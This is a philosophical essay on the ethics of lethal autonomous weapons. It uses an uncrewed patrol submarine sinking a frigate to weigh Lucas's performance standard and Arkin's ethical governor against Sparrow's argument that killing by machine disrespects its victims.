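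A moral agent can act for reasons and deserve blame. Machines have no beliefs, intentions or desires, Lucas writes, so they cannot commit war crimes or answer for what they do. Asaro takes this as a reason to keep the decision to kill away from them. Lucas concludes instead that people should stop asking for ethical machines. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," he writes. They have to be safe and reliable, and their programming has to conform to the law. A machine can work unsupervised and meet those demands without being an agent.

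Lucas, in *Automated Warfare* (2014), gives an example from underwater surveillance. A crewed vessel near disputed islands sends out several uncrewed craft to search an area and report what they find. One of them finds a foreign submarine surveying the seabed for minerals. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary that a third country administers, where the craft may not follow. A human captain would have standing orders to ask headquarters for clearance or break off, and engineers can fairly easily program the craft to do the same. Lucas thinks that on such a "highly scripted" mission the craft has about as much autonomy as a human commander, since both follow the same script.

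The example works because engineers can draw the sanctuary's boundary on a chart, so the craft needs only its own position to detect that it should stop. The frigate with ferry survivors on its deck is a harder case, because the software has to detect that something is unusual before it can break off. If that takes moral understanding as well as better sensors and training data, Lucas has left out something the weapon needs.

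### From a lawful mission to the Arkin test

The precepts paper contains eleven rules, which Lucas offers as a summary of an emerging consensus. He prefers such "soft law", meaning shared professional norms without the force of a treaty, to a ban. Several of the rules combine into an argument for the performance standard:

1. If a mission is lawful and morally justified, it does not become wrong merely because reliable software replaces the people who carry it out. The exceptions are weapons that the law already prohibits, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons that are evil in themselves.
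2. A state owes its own forces every possible reduction of risk on such a mission.
3. A force must use whichever available means promises to comply most closely with the law of war and its rules of engagement.
4. Therefore a machine that complies at least as reliably as people would in similar circumstances may replace them.
5. If the machine promises both less risk to its own side and better compliance, the force must use it.

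The exceptions in the first step matter because a good record cannot make killing by machine permissible if, as Sparrow argued in 2016, it is evil in itself. Lucas deals with this charge in a footnote on the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who wanted to put lethal autonomous weapons in the same category as rape and biological weapons. Lucas finds the comparison unclear and says Wallach relies on a largely discredited objection that machines are not accountable. But Sparrow's objection concerns respect for the person attacked, so someone could accept everything Lucas says about accountability and still hold it.

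The duties in the second and third steps can also conflict. A machine might keep sailors safer than a crewed submarine would but identify ships less well. Lucas requires a force to use a machine only when it does better on both counts, and permits its use only when it complies at least as well as people do. A force therefore cannot lower its standard of care for everyone else to keep its own side safer. People who summarise his view as "use whatever saves our troops" miss this attractive feature.

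Lucas also denies that a force owes its enemies an equal chance. He explains that he is only rejecting the idea that combat should be fair in the way a sport is, and a crewed submarine that fires without warning is not fair in that sense either. His examples are the Taliban and drug cartels, but the point does not depend on the enemy being criminal, so it also applies to the crew of an enemy frigate, who may have done nothing criminal.

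### Why a machine might do better than a crew

None of this shows that any machine passes the test. Arkin gave reasons to expect that one eventually could, and *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), which he and Lucas co-wrote with Marchant, Allenby and others, repeats them. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It may one day have better sensors than people. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence alone might deter some of those crimes.

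Marchant and colleagues' naval example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They cite the shootdown as a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect and neglect information that contradicts their expectations. They argue that engineers can build robots without this weakness.

Some of these advantages are smaller at sea. Sparrow finds Arkin persuasive about how badly people behave in war, but the evidence he mentions comes from American soldiers in Iraq, who fought among civilians. A submarine crew rarely sees its enemy, and anger probably explains few of its mistakes. The Vincennes is better evidence of human error at sea, because its trained crew had good sensors and still misidentified what they detected. But software can make a similar mistake. A program trained to sort ships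 into ten classes may, with high confidence, put an eleventh kind of ship into one of the ten.

The lack of a need for self-preservation is potentially the largest advantage. Sparrow and Lucas point out that uncrewed submarines could take precautions that would be too dangerous for a crew, such as dropping sensor buoys, surfacing for a better look, or using active sonar, which reveals the submarine's position by sending out a pulse of sound. However, a navy may object that losing the vessel would endanger friendly forces that depend on it. If the navy programs the submarine to always stay hidden for this reason, it removes the advantage Arkin describes, which exists only if the navy is willing to lose the submarine to avoid a mistake.

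### The ethical governor

Arkin named his ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. One part of the software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before the weapon can fire. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no order calls for it. Otherwise, it estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a way to attack that keeps it within set limits. On the patrol submarine, the prohibitions might cover hospital ships, neutral waters and ships that have surrendered. The order would be the officer's instruction to attack enemy warships in that area during those 30 days.

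Sparrow objects that the governor does not help identify what the sensors detect. If other software has labelled a hospital ship as a frigate, the governor will check the rules for frigates and allow the torpedo launch.

Sparrow also thinks Arkin has a poor picture of ethics. Arkin's governor needs clear rules and a clear ranking for when they conflict, but moral theories are only sketches of much more complicated intuitions, and philosophers still disagree about how to systematise them. More fundamentally, Sparrow calls ethics "a realm of meanings". Judging whether a killing is murder requires concepts such as intention, rights and justice, and understanding why murder is a great evil also requires seeing its place among other moral and emotional responses. He doubts that a machine could do this without becoming a full moral agent.

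Lucas can accept most of Sparrow's point about meanings, because he never asks the machine to understand murder. A brake that stops a train at a red signal does not need to understand why collisions are bad. Sparrow's point is a stronger objection to the word "ethical" in Arkin's "ethical governor" than to the performance standard.

But the law of war also uses words like "excessive" and "feasible", which engineers cannot turn into a yes-or-no test. Sparrow lists what an attacker has to consider when deciding how many civilian deaths an attack could justify: the military advantage, other ways of getting it, other weapons, the cost of waiting, and the chance of another opportunity. In 2016 he found it hard to imagine any computer judging such things without human-level general intelligence. Sparrow and Lucas report that Lucas is less pessimistic, and that he thinks an important part of the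 machines' promise is that they might judge proportionality better than people, whose own judgement is limited.

These vague terms also make the performance standard hard to apply. To say that a machine complied more reliably than human captains, an examiner has to know the right answer in each test. The answer is obvious for a hospital ship, but to test proportionality the examiners must first agree on how many lives the sinking of a particular frigate is worth. If they disagree, the machine's score will depend on who is on the panel. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article, criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple, easily derived measure. The same criticism applies to supporters who claim that a machine is more reliable than people without saying at which task.

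Arkin's second proposal is to let a human operator watch the machine's reasoning and intervene. Other writers suggest that the machine could ask for instructions when its program cannot resolve a case. Sparrow answers that this gives up the speed and independence that make such weapons useful. He adds that a machine too unreliable to answer an ethical question is also too unreliable to recognise when it needs help. The latter claim is right about cases that nobody anticipated, but it seems too strong in general, because Lucas's surveillance craft can recognise the edge of a sanctuary without being able to weigh the reasons for crossing it.

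### Due care, liability and negligence

Under Lucas's precept of due care, the people who design and build an autonomous weapon must follow his earlier precepts in good faith, which includes testing it rigorously. If they do, he considers their work lawful and morally justifiable. He expects some random errors even then, and would treat them under product liability law, with full compensation for wrongful death, injury or damage.

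Lucas argues that developers who ignore the precepts through culpable ignorance or wilful disregard, for example by skipping safety tests or falsifying the results, could face trial for war crimes. He would accept the death penalty in countries that have it. Another precept requires developers to set numerical benchmarks for human performance before testing begins, so that nobody can choose a convenient standard afterwards. He also wants everyone involved in developing, buying or using the weapons to attend a seminar on the precepts, lasting at least eight hours, and sign a copy of them.

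In his later book, *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2023) again emphasizes the professions. He examines the norms that oblige engineers and military personnel to avoid reckless endangerment and criminal negligence, and asks how their professions might improve these voluntary constraints.

The precepts shift much of the moral judgment from the attack to the years before it. A captain has minutes to consider a contact, whereas engineers have years to test the software, and investigators can review the engineers' records. But the engineers will never see the contact. Product liability is also hard to apply in war. The owner of a faulty car can sue the manufacturer, but Lucas does not explain how the family of a drowned fisherman from a neutral country would bring a claim against a navy's supplier while the war continues.

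### Twenty civilian deaths or thirty

Even a machine that passes the test may kill civilians. Sparrow asks whether someone who kills two civilians for every ten combatants can justify it by pointing out that others kill three. If soldiers kill at the higher rate and a machine at the lower one, soldiers will kill 30 civilians for every 100 combatants and the machine will kill 20, so anyone who forbids the machine has to justify ten more civilian deaths.

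Sparrow denies that the lower figure is enough. He suggests that when innocent lives are at stake, the relevant standard may be perfection. We can reasonably expect people never to target civilians or use disproportionate force, because they are able and free not to, even though they often fail. If it is unreasonable to expect the same of a machine, whoever sends it into combat accepts some violations in advance. Sparrow thinks one could defend this only by holding that the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

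His example is persuasive largely because it is about killing civilians "deliberately or negligently". A soldier who shoots two prisoners cannot excuse himself by saying that his comrade shot three. But a machine has no intentions, and if its makers and users took all the care that Lucas requires, its errors may not be negligent either. They would be more like the mistakes of a conscientious soldier who fires at what looks like an armed man in bad light, and armies let soldiers fight even though some will make such mistakes.

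Sparrow could reply that a commander who deploys the machine knows roughly how many mistakes to expect. But so does a commander who sends soldiers, if the figure of three per ten is well established. The remaining difference is that a soldier who unlawfully kills a civilian chooses to do so and bears much of the blame. When a machine kills a civilian, nobody else has made a choice in between, so the death results more directly from the commander's decision. That may be a reason for her to feel more responsible for the 20 than for the 30, but it is a weak reason to prefer the 30, especially for the people who might be among the extra ten.

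Perfection is a plausible standard for effort, because everyone who uses force must do all they reasonably can to avoid killing civilians, even if they already do better than average. Requiring perfect results, however, would rule out human soldiers as well as machines, and so nearly all war. Some people accept that conclusion, but it is an argument for pacifism and gives no special reason to object to autonomous weapons.

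The figures have other weaknesses that matter more in practice. Lucas's standard is compliance with the law, which a count of deaths does not measure. The law allows some civilian deaths as a side effect of attacks on military targets. If 25 of the 30 civilian deaths caused by the soldiers were lawful in this sense and none of the 20 caused by the machine were, the machine would fail the test even though it killed fewer civilians.

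The comparison also assumes that the machine replaces a crew that would have fought, and that it does the same amount of fighting. At two civilians per ten combatants, the machine reaches 30 civilian deaths once it has killed 150 combatants, so a navy that sends machines on 50 percent more missions than it would have sent crews on could lose the whole benefit. If it sends machines only to places too dangerous for crews, the machine's 20 civilian deaths might not have happened without it, because nobody would have attacked.

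### Whether civilians would choose the safer weapon

Some defenders of autonomous weapons appeal to what civilians want, hoping to avoid the charge that they are merely counting deaths. Sparrow takes his example from the historian Brian Williams, who argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes on al-Qaeda to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army did far more damage. If the people at risk would choose autonomous weapons, it seems high-handed for others to refuse on their behalf.

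Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced. The civilians did not start the conflict, and the attacker in effect threatens them with either machines or frightened, badly trained soldiers. Choosing the machines may be rational, but that choice does not justify using them, just as a robbery victim who prefers being threatened with a knife to being threatened with a gun has not agreed to the robbery.

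He is right that the preference cannot make an unjustified attack permissible. But if the attack is justified on other grounds and will happen anyway, the people at risk have a strong claim that the attacker should use the method that endangers them least, and their preference is good evidence of which method that is. Lucas does not need their consent for this conclusion, because he already requires a force to choose the means that complies best with the law.

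The Pakistani case is also poor evidence about autonomy, since people remotely piloted those drones. In most future cases nobody will have asked the civilians, so, as Sparrow notes, the argument will have to rely on what they would prefer. That is easiest to guess if the new weapon lowers everyone's risk. Suppose that 10,000 civilians live in a war zone and the machine kills 20 of them where soldiers would have killed 30. If the danger is evenly spread, each person's risk falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and all of them have reason to prefer the machine. But the 20 might all be fishermen whose boats the software misidentifies as patrol craft. If soldiers would have recognised the boats, the fishermen would have good reason to prefer soldiers, even though soldiers would kill more civilians in total.

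### Did Lucas change his mind?

Some citations suggest that Lucas once accepted the perfection objection himself. Sparrow writes in an endnote that Lucas pointed out to him that Lucas had already "rehearsed" the argument in his 2011 article "Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics". Sparrow and Lucas cite the same article, along with a 2013 chapter by Lucas, when they write that there may be something troubling about justifying a weapon solely because it makes no more mistakes than the alternative. They add that they may well disagree about this, and they ask readers in an endnote to compare Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* with Lucas's *Automated Warfare*.

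The dates do not support the inference that Lucas demanded perfection until 2013 and accepted human performance from 2014. In his 2013 precepts paper, he cites the 2011 article as a source for the Arkin test, so the article in which he rehearsed the objection to that test also discussed the test itself. He also cites the 2013 chapter when he calls for machines that function reliably and "fully in conformance" with the law.

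More probably, Lucas held both ideas throughout and applied them at different stages. The precepts paper requires machines that work "without error or accident", yet permits their use once they do as well as people. These standards are compatible if engineers must aim for perfection but a force may start using the machines at human-level performance. On that view, Lucas could agree, as he did in the joint paper, that the duty not to take life unnecessarily "demands perfection" and still allow an imperfect machine to replace people who perform worse. The joint paper leaves open whether that improvement is enough, and the endnotes do not show that Lucas ever thought it insufficient.

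### The patrol submarine under Lucas's precepts

The patrol case easily satisfies the early steps of Lucas's argument. A crewed submarine could lawfully have sunk the frigate, so replacing the crew with reliable software does not by itself make the mission wrong, and it spares the crew a dangerous month. Whether the uncrewed submarine may go then depends on evidence that it would comply with the law at least as well as a captain and crew would on the same patrol.

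That evidence would be hard to get. Submarines have sunk only a handful of warships since 1945, so there is almost no modern record of how often captains attack the wrong ship. The navy would have to take its benchmark from exercises and simulations. Testing the machine also requires many trials. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it attacks the wrong ship less than once in 100 attempts therefore takes about 300 flawless trials, and showing less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Simulators can run that many trials, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation, and an enemy will look for situations that the testers left out.

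Autonomous weapons with a low average error rate may still all make the same mistake at once. If each of twenty captains has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a certain decoy, and they decide independently, it is almost impossible that all of them will misread it. Twenty submarines running the same software might all do so. The expected number of mistakes could be 0.2 in both fleets, but the worst outcome is far more likely with the machines. A navy applying Lucas's standard should therefore compare the worst plausible failures as well as the averages.

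Even if the submarine passes all these tests, Lucas has another precept, which he credits to Asaro, that nobody may delegate the decision to attack an enemy with lethal force "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight". On day 19 nobody was overseeing the submarine. If "oversight" means that someone watches the attack and can stop it, Lucas's own rules forbid the patrol, however good the submarine's record.

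The stricter reading of the precept is more natural than a looser one that counts the officer's choice of area, period and target as oversight. Someone launches every weapon and gives it a task, so on the looser reading the precept would forbid almost nothing. It would also be strange to credit Asaro with a rule that permits what he most objects to. The stricter reading fits Lucas's surveillance craft, which queries headquarters or breaks off when it reaches the limit of its orders. It also makes Lucas less permissive than his own test.

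On the stricter reading, Lucas and Asaro would both keep the submarine in port, but they would want different changes before letting it sail. Lucas could accept a human who supervised the attack and could stop it, provided the machine had been shown to perform well enough. Asaro's 2012 principle would still require that person to decide whether to sink the frigate.

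## Sparrow's argument from respect for the enemy

Sparrow thinks that sending an autonomous weapon to kill people wrongs them because it expresses disrespect for them, even if they are enemy combatants whom the attacker may lawfully kill. He does not regard autonomous weapons as inherently indiscriminate, and his objection would apply to the patrol submarine even if it passed every test that Lucas sets.

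Sparrow has to explain how anyone can owe respect to a person he is trying to kill, and he takes his answer from an essay that the American philosopher Thomas Nagel published during the Vietnam War.

### Nagel on hostility as a relation between people

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, asks why some ways of fighting are wrong even when they would shorten a war or save lives. He contrasts utilitarians, who consider first what will happen, with those he calls absolutists, who consider first what they are doing to people. Absolutists also care about results, but they rule out certain acts, such as murder and torture, in all cases. Pacifists rule out all killing, but Nagel wants to permit some killing in war while forbidding massacres, so he needs a principle that explains both.

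Nagel holds that fighting someone is a relation to that person, and that the hostility must respond to something about him that justifies it. A candidate for office may believe that his opponent is a dangerous demagogue. If he blackmails the opponent by threatening to reveal his wife's alcoholism, he attacks him through something unrelated to the danger. A machine-gunner who fires at a man throwing grenades responds directly to the threat. If he shot the man's wife and children to distract him, he would be using them. Nagel regards the bombing of Hiroshima as the same act on a larger scale.

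This principle limits both whom an army may attack, since noncombatants pose no threat, and what it may do to combatants. Nagel condemns flamethrowers and expanding bullets because they do far more to the human being than is needed to stop the soldier. He explains the protection of medics similarly. They attend to needs that a wounded man has as a human being, and the enemy's quarrel is only with him as a soldier.

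Nagel admits that the underlying idea is difficult to state. Roughly, he holds that whatever one intentionally does to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", meaning as someone with his own point of view. It should express an attitude to him and not merely to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Otherwise, violence becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". Nagel tentatively connects this with what an attacker could say to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me." Nobody could offer the people of Hiroshima a comparable justification for burning them to put pressure on their government.

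The patrol submarine's attack is not clearly wrong on this account. The submarine attacks the frigate because it is an enemy warship, which makes it a proper target, and the weapon is an ordinary torpedo. A survivor who asked why the frigate was attacked could get the same answer as from a human captain. The phrase about bureaucracy fits an officer who signs orders and then works on something else, but Nagel applies it to attacks on the wrong people, or on people who merely stand in the way of some goal.

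In a footnote, Nagel wonders whether modern war has become too impersonal and too large to be an acceptable form of hostility at all, in which case his view would amount to pacifism in practice. He does not pursue the idea, and he doubts that a technology determines how it is used. But the footnote shows a difficulty for anyone who wants to use his principle against autonomous weapons in particular. If the principle requires a close personal relation, it also rules out artillery and crewed submarines, but if a distant relation is enough, it may permit an autonomous submarine.

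### Is the machine the killer or the weapon?

Sparrow argues that following the rules of war is a way of respecting people. An attacker who asks whether someone is a combatant accepts that this person might have a right not to be attacked, and so recognises him as a fellow member of the moral community. A machine can sort combatants from civilians correctly without recognising anyone. If the machine chooses whom to attack, nobody has decided whether the victims should live or die, so the relation that Nagel requires is missing.

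Sparrow thinks that this explains much of the popular fear of "killer robots", but he objects that it treats the robot as the killer. Unless the robot is a moral agent, one could just as well call it a tool that a person uses to kill. The relation that matters would then be between the officer who launches the weapon and the people she means to kill.

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon does not know who the people it targets are, but this is common in war. Sparrow describes a missile officer who fires a cruise missile at a distant set of coordinates. She should be confident that the people there are lawful targets, but she is unlikely to know who they are. Someone who lays a mine does not know who its victim will be either, and there may not yet be any fact about who will set it off. If people can respect their enemies while using these weapons, Sparrow cannot see why an officer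 who launches an autonomous weapon could not do so too. He adds that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about long-range missiles and mines.

Sparrow also has some reservations about calling the machine a tool. The more its supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe it merely carries out its user's intentions. It might be an "artificial agent" with just enough agency to break the connection between the officer and the victim. His earlier argument about responsibility depends on a similar idea. But he suspects that such agency requires a richer kind of autonomy than he has assumed, and he thinks some of the weapons then in early development would have no agency at all.

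The submarine can usefully be compared to an attack dog, which makes choices although it is not a moral agent. A handler who sends the dog into a dark building has not chosen whom it will bite, but we would still say that he attacked whoever was inside. His intention reached the victim through the dog's choice, because he sent the dog to choose a target. The officer in the patrol case likewise intended to sink whichever enemy warships came along. If the submarine had torpedoed a hospital ship, it would be much less natural to say that it had carried out her intention. In the case of the frigate, it seems right to describe the submarine as her weapon, and therefore to conclude that she stands in some relation to the frigate's crew.

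### Corpses and the meaning of an act

Sparrow allows that there may be a relation, but argues that it is a disrespectful one. Whether treatment is respectful depends partly on shared social understandings. Nagel had made the same point in a footnote, where he said that punching someone in the mouth can seem a fitting reply to an insult because, in our culture, a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury. So convention can partly determine which acts an absolute rule forbids.

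Sparrow's main example is the treatment of enemy dead. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet almost everyone regards it as a war crime. Sparrow thinks it is wrong because it expresses contempt for the dead man's humanity. Cultures can share a duty to treat the dead with respect and still differ over which acts express contempt. For example, Herodotus tells of Greeks, who burned their dead, and Callatiae, who ate theirs, each horrified by the other's custom.

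Navies take this duty seriously. In June 1942, Australia held a funeral with naval honours for four Japanese submariners who had just taken part in an attack on Sydney Harbour that killed 21 Allied sailors. The ceremony could not benefit the four men, but throwing their bodies on a rubbish heap would have wronged them.

Sparrow claims that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows deep disrespect for the value of a human life. His argument can then be put in five steps:

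1. Even in war, people must treat those they attack in a way that is compatible with respect for their humanity.
2. Shared social understandings partly determine what counts as respectful treatment.
3. According to present understandings, sending a machine to select and kill people is profoundly disrespectful.
4. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon uses the whole machine, and not only its missile or torpedo, as her means of killing.
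5. Therefore she treats the people it kills with disrespect, even if they are all lawful targets.

In the fourth step, Sparrow answers a common defence of autonomous weapons. Their supporters point out that a Hellfire missile does the same thing to its victim whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. At sea, the same torpedo could come from a submarine with or without a crew. Sparrow replies that anyone who calls the machine a tool has to count it as part of the means. The officer in the patrol case killed the frigate's crew by sending a submarine that could fire a torpedo without her. This reply is convincing, but it shows only that the means could be disrespectful even when the torpedo alone is not. Whether using the autonomous submarine is disrespectful depends on the third step.

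### In what sense the weapon is evil in itself

Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, meaning that using them is wrong no matter how many civilians die. He therefore gives little weight to the suggestion that we should wait and see how well they perform. If he is right, these weapons fall under Lucas's exception to the performance standard.

The phrase is surprising, though, in an argument that appeals to convention. Lawyers traditionally contrast acts that are evil in themselves with acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them, such as driving on the left in France. Sparrow admits that it is "more than a little intellectually unsettling" to use a law to put weapons in the first category. He answers that people have always disagreed about which weapons belong there, and recognised chemical weapons as prohibited only after a period of argument. If the campaign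 against autonomous weapons succeeds, he writes, we will think that the campaigners recognised truths that existed before the ban.

His position is consistent if "in itself" means "whatever the results". Mutilating the dead is wrong in that sense, even though custom helps to decide what mutilation is. But people usually take the phrase to mean that an act would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, as rape would be. By Sparrow's reasoning, killing by machine could become acceptable if enough people stopped minding. He acknowledges that because convention settles what respect requires, the case against these weapons is "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he still considers it strong enough to justify seeking a treaty.

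### What the surveys found

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, conducted the survey Sparrow cites. In 2013 she asked about 1,000 Americans for their views on robotic weapons that can "independently make targeting and firing decisions" with no human in the loop. Thirty-nine per cent were strongly opposed and another 16 per cent somewhat opposed. This modest majority is limited support for a claim about what "most people" strongly feel, since fewer than four in ten chose the strongest answer.

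People may also oppose such weapons for reasons other than disrespect. They may expect the weapons to malfunction, oppose war in general, or fear that rich countries will become even stronger. Better evidence of people's reasons comes from a 28-country survey published in 2021 by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against the weapons. The survey question explained what the weapons are. About 42 per cent of respondents strongly opposed their use and 19 per cent somewhat opposed it. Among these opponents, 66 per cent agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. So roughly 40 per cent of all respondents gave a reason close to Sparrow's, though their answers don't show what they thought was wrong with letting machines kill.

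Survey answers about autonomous weapons also depend on the circumstances the question describes. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz argued that earlier research had asked Americans about the weapons without context. He ran two survey experiments, giving respondents different information and comparing their answers. Support was significantly higher among respondents told that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. The weapons' usefulness for protecting American forces also affected support.

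Horowitz's results are awkward for Sparrow, but they do not refute him. People also become more willing to accept torture when they feel threatened, which does not show that they never thought it degrading. They may think that an act is disrespectful and that they have to do it anyway. But the results do suggest that many people treat their objection to autonomous weapons as one consideration among others, whereas few would say that mutilating corpses becomes acceptable once the enemy starts doing it.

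None of these survey questions is about ships, and someone who pictures a robot hunting people through a town may have no settled opinion about combat between a submarine and a frigate. All three surveys are also a poor guide to what people think in 2026, because they predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made armed drones familiar to anyone who follows the news.

Even a perfect survey of opinion might not identify a convention, because a convention is more than a widely held opinion. People also follow it and expect others to follow it. Armies had customs about the enemy's dead long before anyone wrote them into law, and soldiers who break these customs usually know it. In 2013, hardly anyone surveyed had any experience of autonomous weapons or knew of a custom about them. Their answers may have shown how an existing convention applies to a new case, as Sparrow assumes,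 or they may have been first reactions to something unfamiliar.

### Revulsion and unfamiliarity

Revulsion could support Sparrow's conclusion in two ways. It might be evidence that the act is wrong independently of how people feel about it. In that case, it matters a great deal whether people are merely reacting to something new, because new things often disgust people for no good reason. Revulsion might instead help to make the act wrong by giving it an insulting meaning. Its origin would then matter less, since a gesture can be rude even if nobody remembers why.

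Sparrow mainly needs the second way, which protects him from the objection that people are just unused to the technology. But some shared attitudes deserve no deference. Suppose an enemy's sailors considered it a disgrace for a woman to kill them. Their belief would give a navy no reason to remove women from its submarines, even if most of the world agreed. We would say that the convention is unjust and that nobody has to honour it. So we have to ask whether a convention is decent before relying on it.

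The convention against killing by machine easily passes that test because it demeans nobody. It is meant to mark the seriousness of taking a life. That gives an attacker some reason to honour it, but it is unclear how strong that reason is.

Sparrow notes that the public came to accept artillery and submarines, and that its revulsion at autonomous weapons might also fade once they are a familiar part of war. If it does, his argument "will eventually lapse". He guesses that outrage is more likely to grow, because people have reasons to preserve a distinction between themselves and machines.

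Submarines are a hard case for Sparrow. Suppose that most people in 1910 thought it contemptuous to sink a ship from hiding. By Sparrow's reasoning, the first submarine captains wronged their victims in a way that later captains did not, although both attacked in the same way. It may be more natural to say that the early critics were mistaken about what was disrespectful. Supporters of autonomous weapons think that today's critics are making a similar mistake.

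It would also be odd if a navy could make an act stop being wrong by doing it often enough. Sparrow could reply that the early victims would still have been wronged, just as a person insulted with a word was still insulted even if the word later stops being offensive. He could add that some conventions survive constant violation. Soldiers have mutilated corpses in many wars, and people still find it revolting. If revulsion at killing by machine lasted through decades of use, that would be good evidence that it is more than a reaction to something unfamiliar. But Sparrow wants to prohibit the weapons before they are in use, when nobody can have that evidence.

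### The exchange with Jenkins and Purves

In *A Response to Robert Sparrow*, published in the same journal later that year, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016) argue that the difference Sparrow sees between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. They reason that if using a cruise missile can express respect for the people it kills, so can using an autonomous weapon, and if neither can, autonomous weapons are no worse than what armies already use.

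Sparrow had conceded much of this when he discussed the missile officer. His remaining claim was that people regard the two kinds of weapon differently. Jenkins and Purves accept that public aversion counts against adopting a technology. But they argue that many things besides the moral truth sway public opinion, so ethicists should not let it decide the matter when they cannot find a solid moral distinction to support it.

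That demand seems too strict. The Greeks and the Callatiae treated their dead differently, and only shared understanding made one practice respectful in Greece and the other an outrage. If convention can make such a difference for corpses, Sparrow does not need to find a further difference between missiles and robots. He still has to show that the convention exists, and the surveys are only weak evidence that it does.

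Jenkins and Purves also suggest that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, using the weapons would be consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. This is a better objection, because the army owes civilians respect too. It would be strange to let ten more civilians die to spare enemy soldiers an insult, particularly when the army will kill those soldiers either way.

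Sparrow could answer that respect limits what we may do to each person and that we may not trade it for better results. Nagel says this about murder and torture, but the claim is less plausible for wrongs that depend on convention. Suppose a dead soldier's thumbprint would unlock a device and stop an attack on a village, but using it requires cutting off the thumb. Most people would probably say to cut it off. They might add that someone should bury the man with care afterwards, which suggests the duty of respect still counts but saving the village matters more.

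The argument from civilian lives has less force at sea, where there are fewer civilians to save. A navy that sent the patrol submarine would mainly weigh disrespect to the enemy against the safety of its own sailors. Protecting them is still a strong reason to use the machine, but it is less impartial, and an enemy sailor has less reason to accept it.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), starts from the idea that some means of war are evil in themselves and criticises the usual explanations of it. Philosophers often claim that certain weapons can never comply with distinction and proportionality, but compliance depends on context. Antipersonnel mines around a fixed installation, in a marked area fenced off from civilians, need not be indiscriminate. And if a weapon were evil only because it broke those two rules, a separate category of evil means would be redundant. Sparrow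 finds the idea that some weapons cause disproportionate suffering more persuasive, but he writes that it looks weaker once we consider honestly how much suffering accepted weapons cause.

These criticisms are sound, and they help to explain why Sparrow turned to respect. Burning to death in a ship hit by an ordinary missile is probably as bad as many deaths from prohibited weapons, so something other than suffering has to explain the category if it is more than a historical accident. But it could be partly an accident. States have often banned weapons that they did not need, or that they feared more than they valued, and afterwards described them as uniquely evil. Ruling out the other explanations supports an account based on respect only if the category is more than an accident.

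### Later replies

Jenkins and Purves later developed their own respect argument with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a combatant is killed by a machine or a human. They propose that combatants are parties to a kind of contract, in which each gives up only the right not to be attacked by other human combatants. In their view, someone who sends a machine to kill tries to give it a permission she cannot transfer, because it cannot understand the value of a life. She thereby breaks the contract and disrespects the people she targets.

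This account has an advantage over Sparrow's because it does not depend on what the public thinks of robots. But Sparrow's question about agents and tools also applies to it. If the machine is the officer's weapon, she uses her permission herself rather than transferring it. The terms of the contract are also uncertain. No sailor ever signed it, so we have to infer them from what sailors can expect, and anyone who has served on a warship since 1914 could expect to meet mines. If the contract allows sailors to be killed by a mine that nobody was watching, Skerker and colleagues need to explain why it doesn't allow them to be killed by a submarine that nobody was watching. They could say that a mine makes no decisions and so does not take a combatant's place. That may be right, but it makes the submarine more objectionable than the mine, even though the submarine is better at distinguishing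 between targets.

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, argues that Sparrow's view would forbid a war that is obviously permissible. In the ideal war he imagines, states have agreed to send only machines, to fight in an area without civilians, and to accept the outcome, so no human being is harmed. Madock concludes that Sparrow's view must be wrong. He does not want armies to deploy these weapons, but he wants philosophers to look harder for what is actually wrong with them.

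The objection fails because Sparrow's argument concerns how an attacker treats the person attacked, and in Madock's war nobody attacks a person. If one uncrewed submarine sinks another, there is no crew to disrespect. The thought experiment does show that Sparrow's reasons apply to killing people with autonomous weapons, not to everything such weapons could do. A rule based on those reasons could permit an autonomous vessel that hunts only other uncrewed vessels.

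Sparrow has also returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle moves from autonomous weapon systems to "autonomous military operations". An argument about the absence of human decisions extends naturally to such operations, because software can also plan the missions on which people still fire the weapons.

### The torpedo officer and the frigate's crew

A defender of the patrol submarine might say that respect for persons is irrelevant because its target was a ship. The officer wanted to remove a frigate from the war and would have been just as satisfied if everyone aboard had survived. On this view, the deaths were a side effect, and she did not need to stand in any particular relation to the crew.

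Nagel discusses a similar excuse, in which forces that bomb a village because guerrillas are hiding there might describe the other villagers' deaths as a side effect of attacking the area. He finds this kind of description too easy to manipulate, and prefers to distinguish between what we do to people and what merely happens to them as a result of what we do. Under that distinction, killing the villagers is something the bombers do to them. In the same way, whoever torpedoes a frigate with 150 people aboard does something to those people, so Nagel's requirement applies to them.

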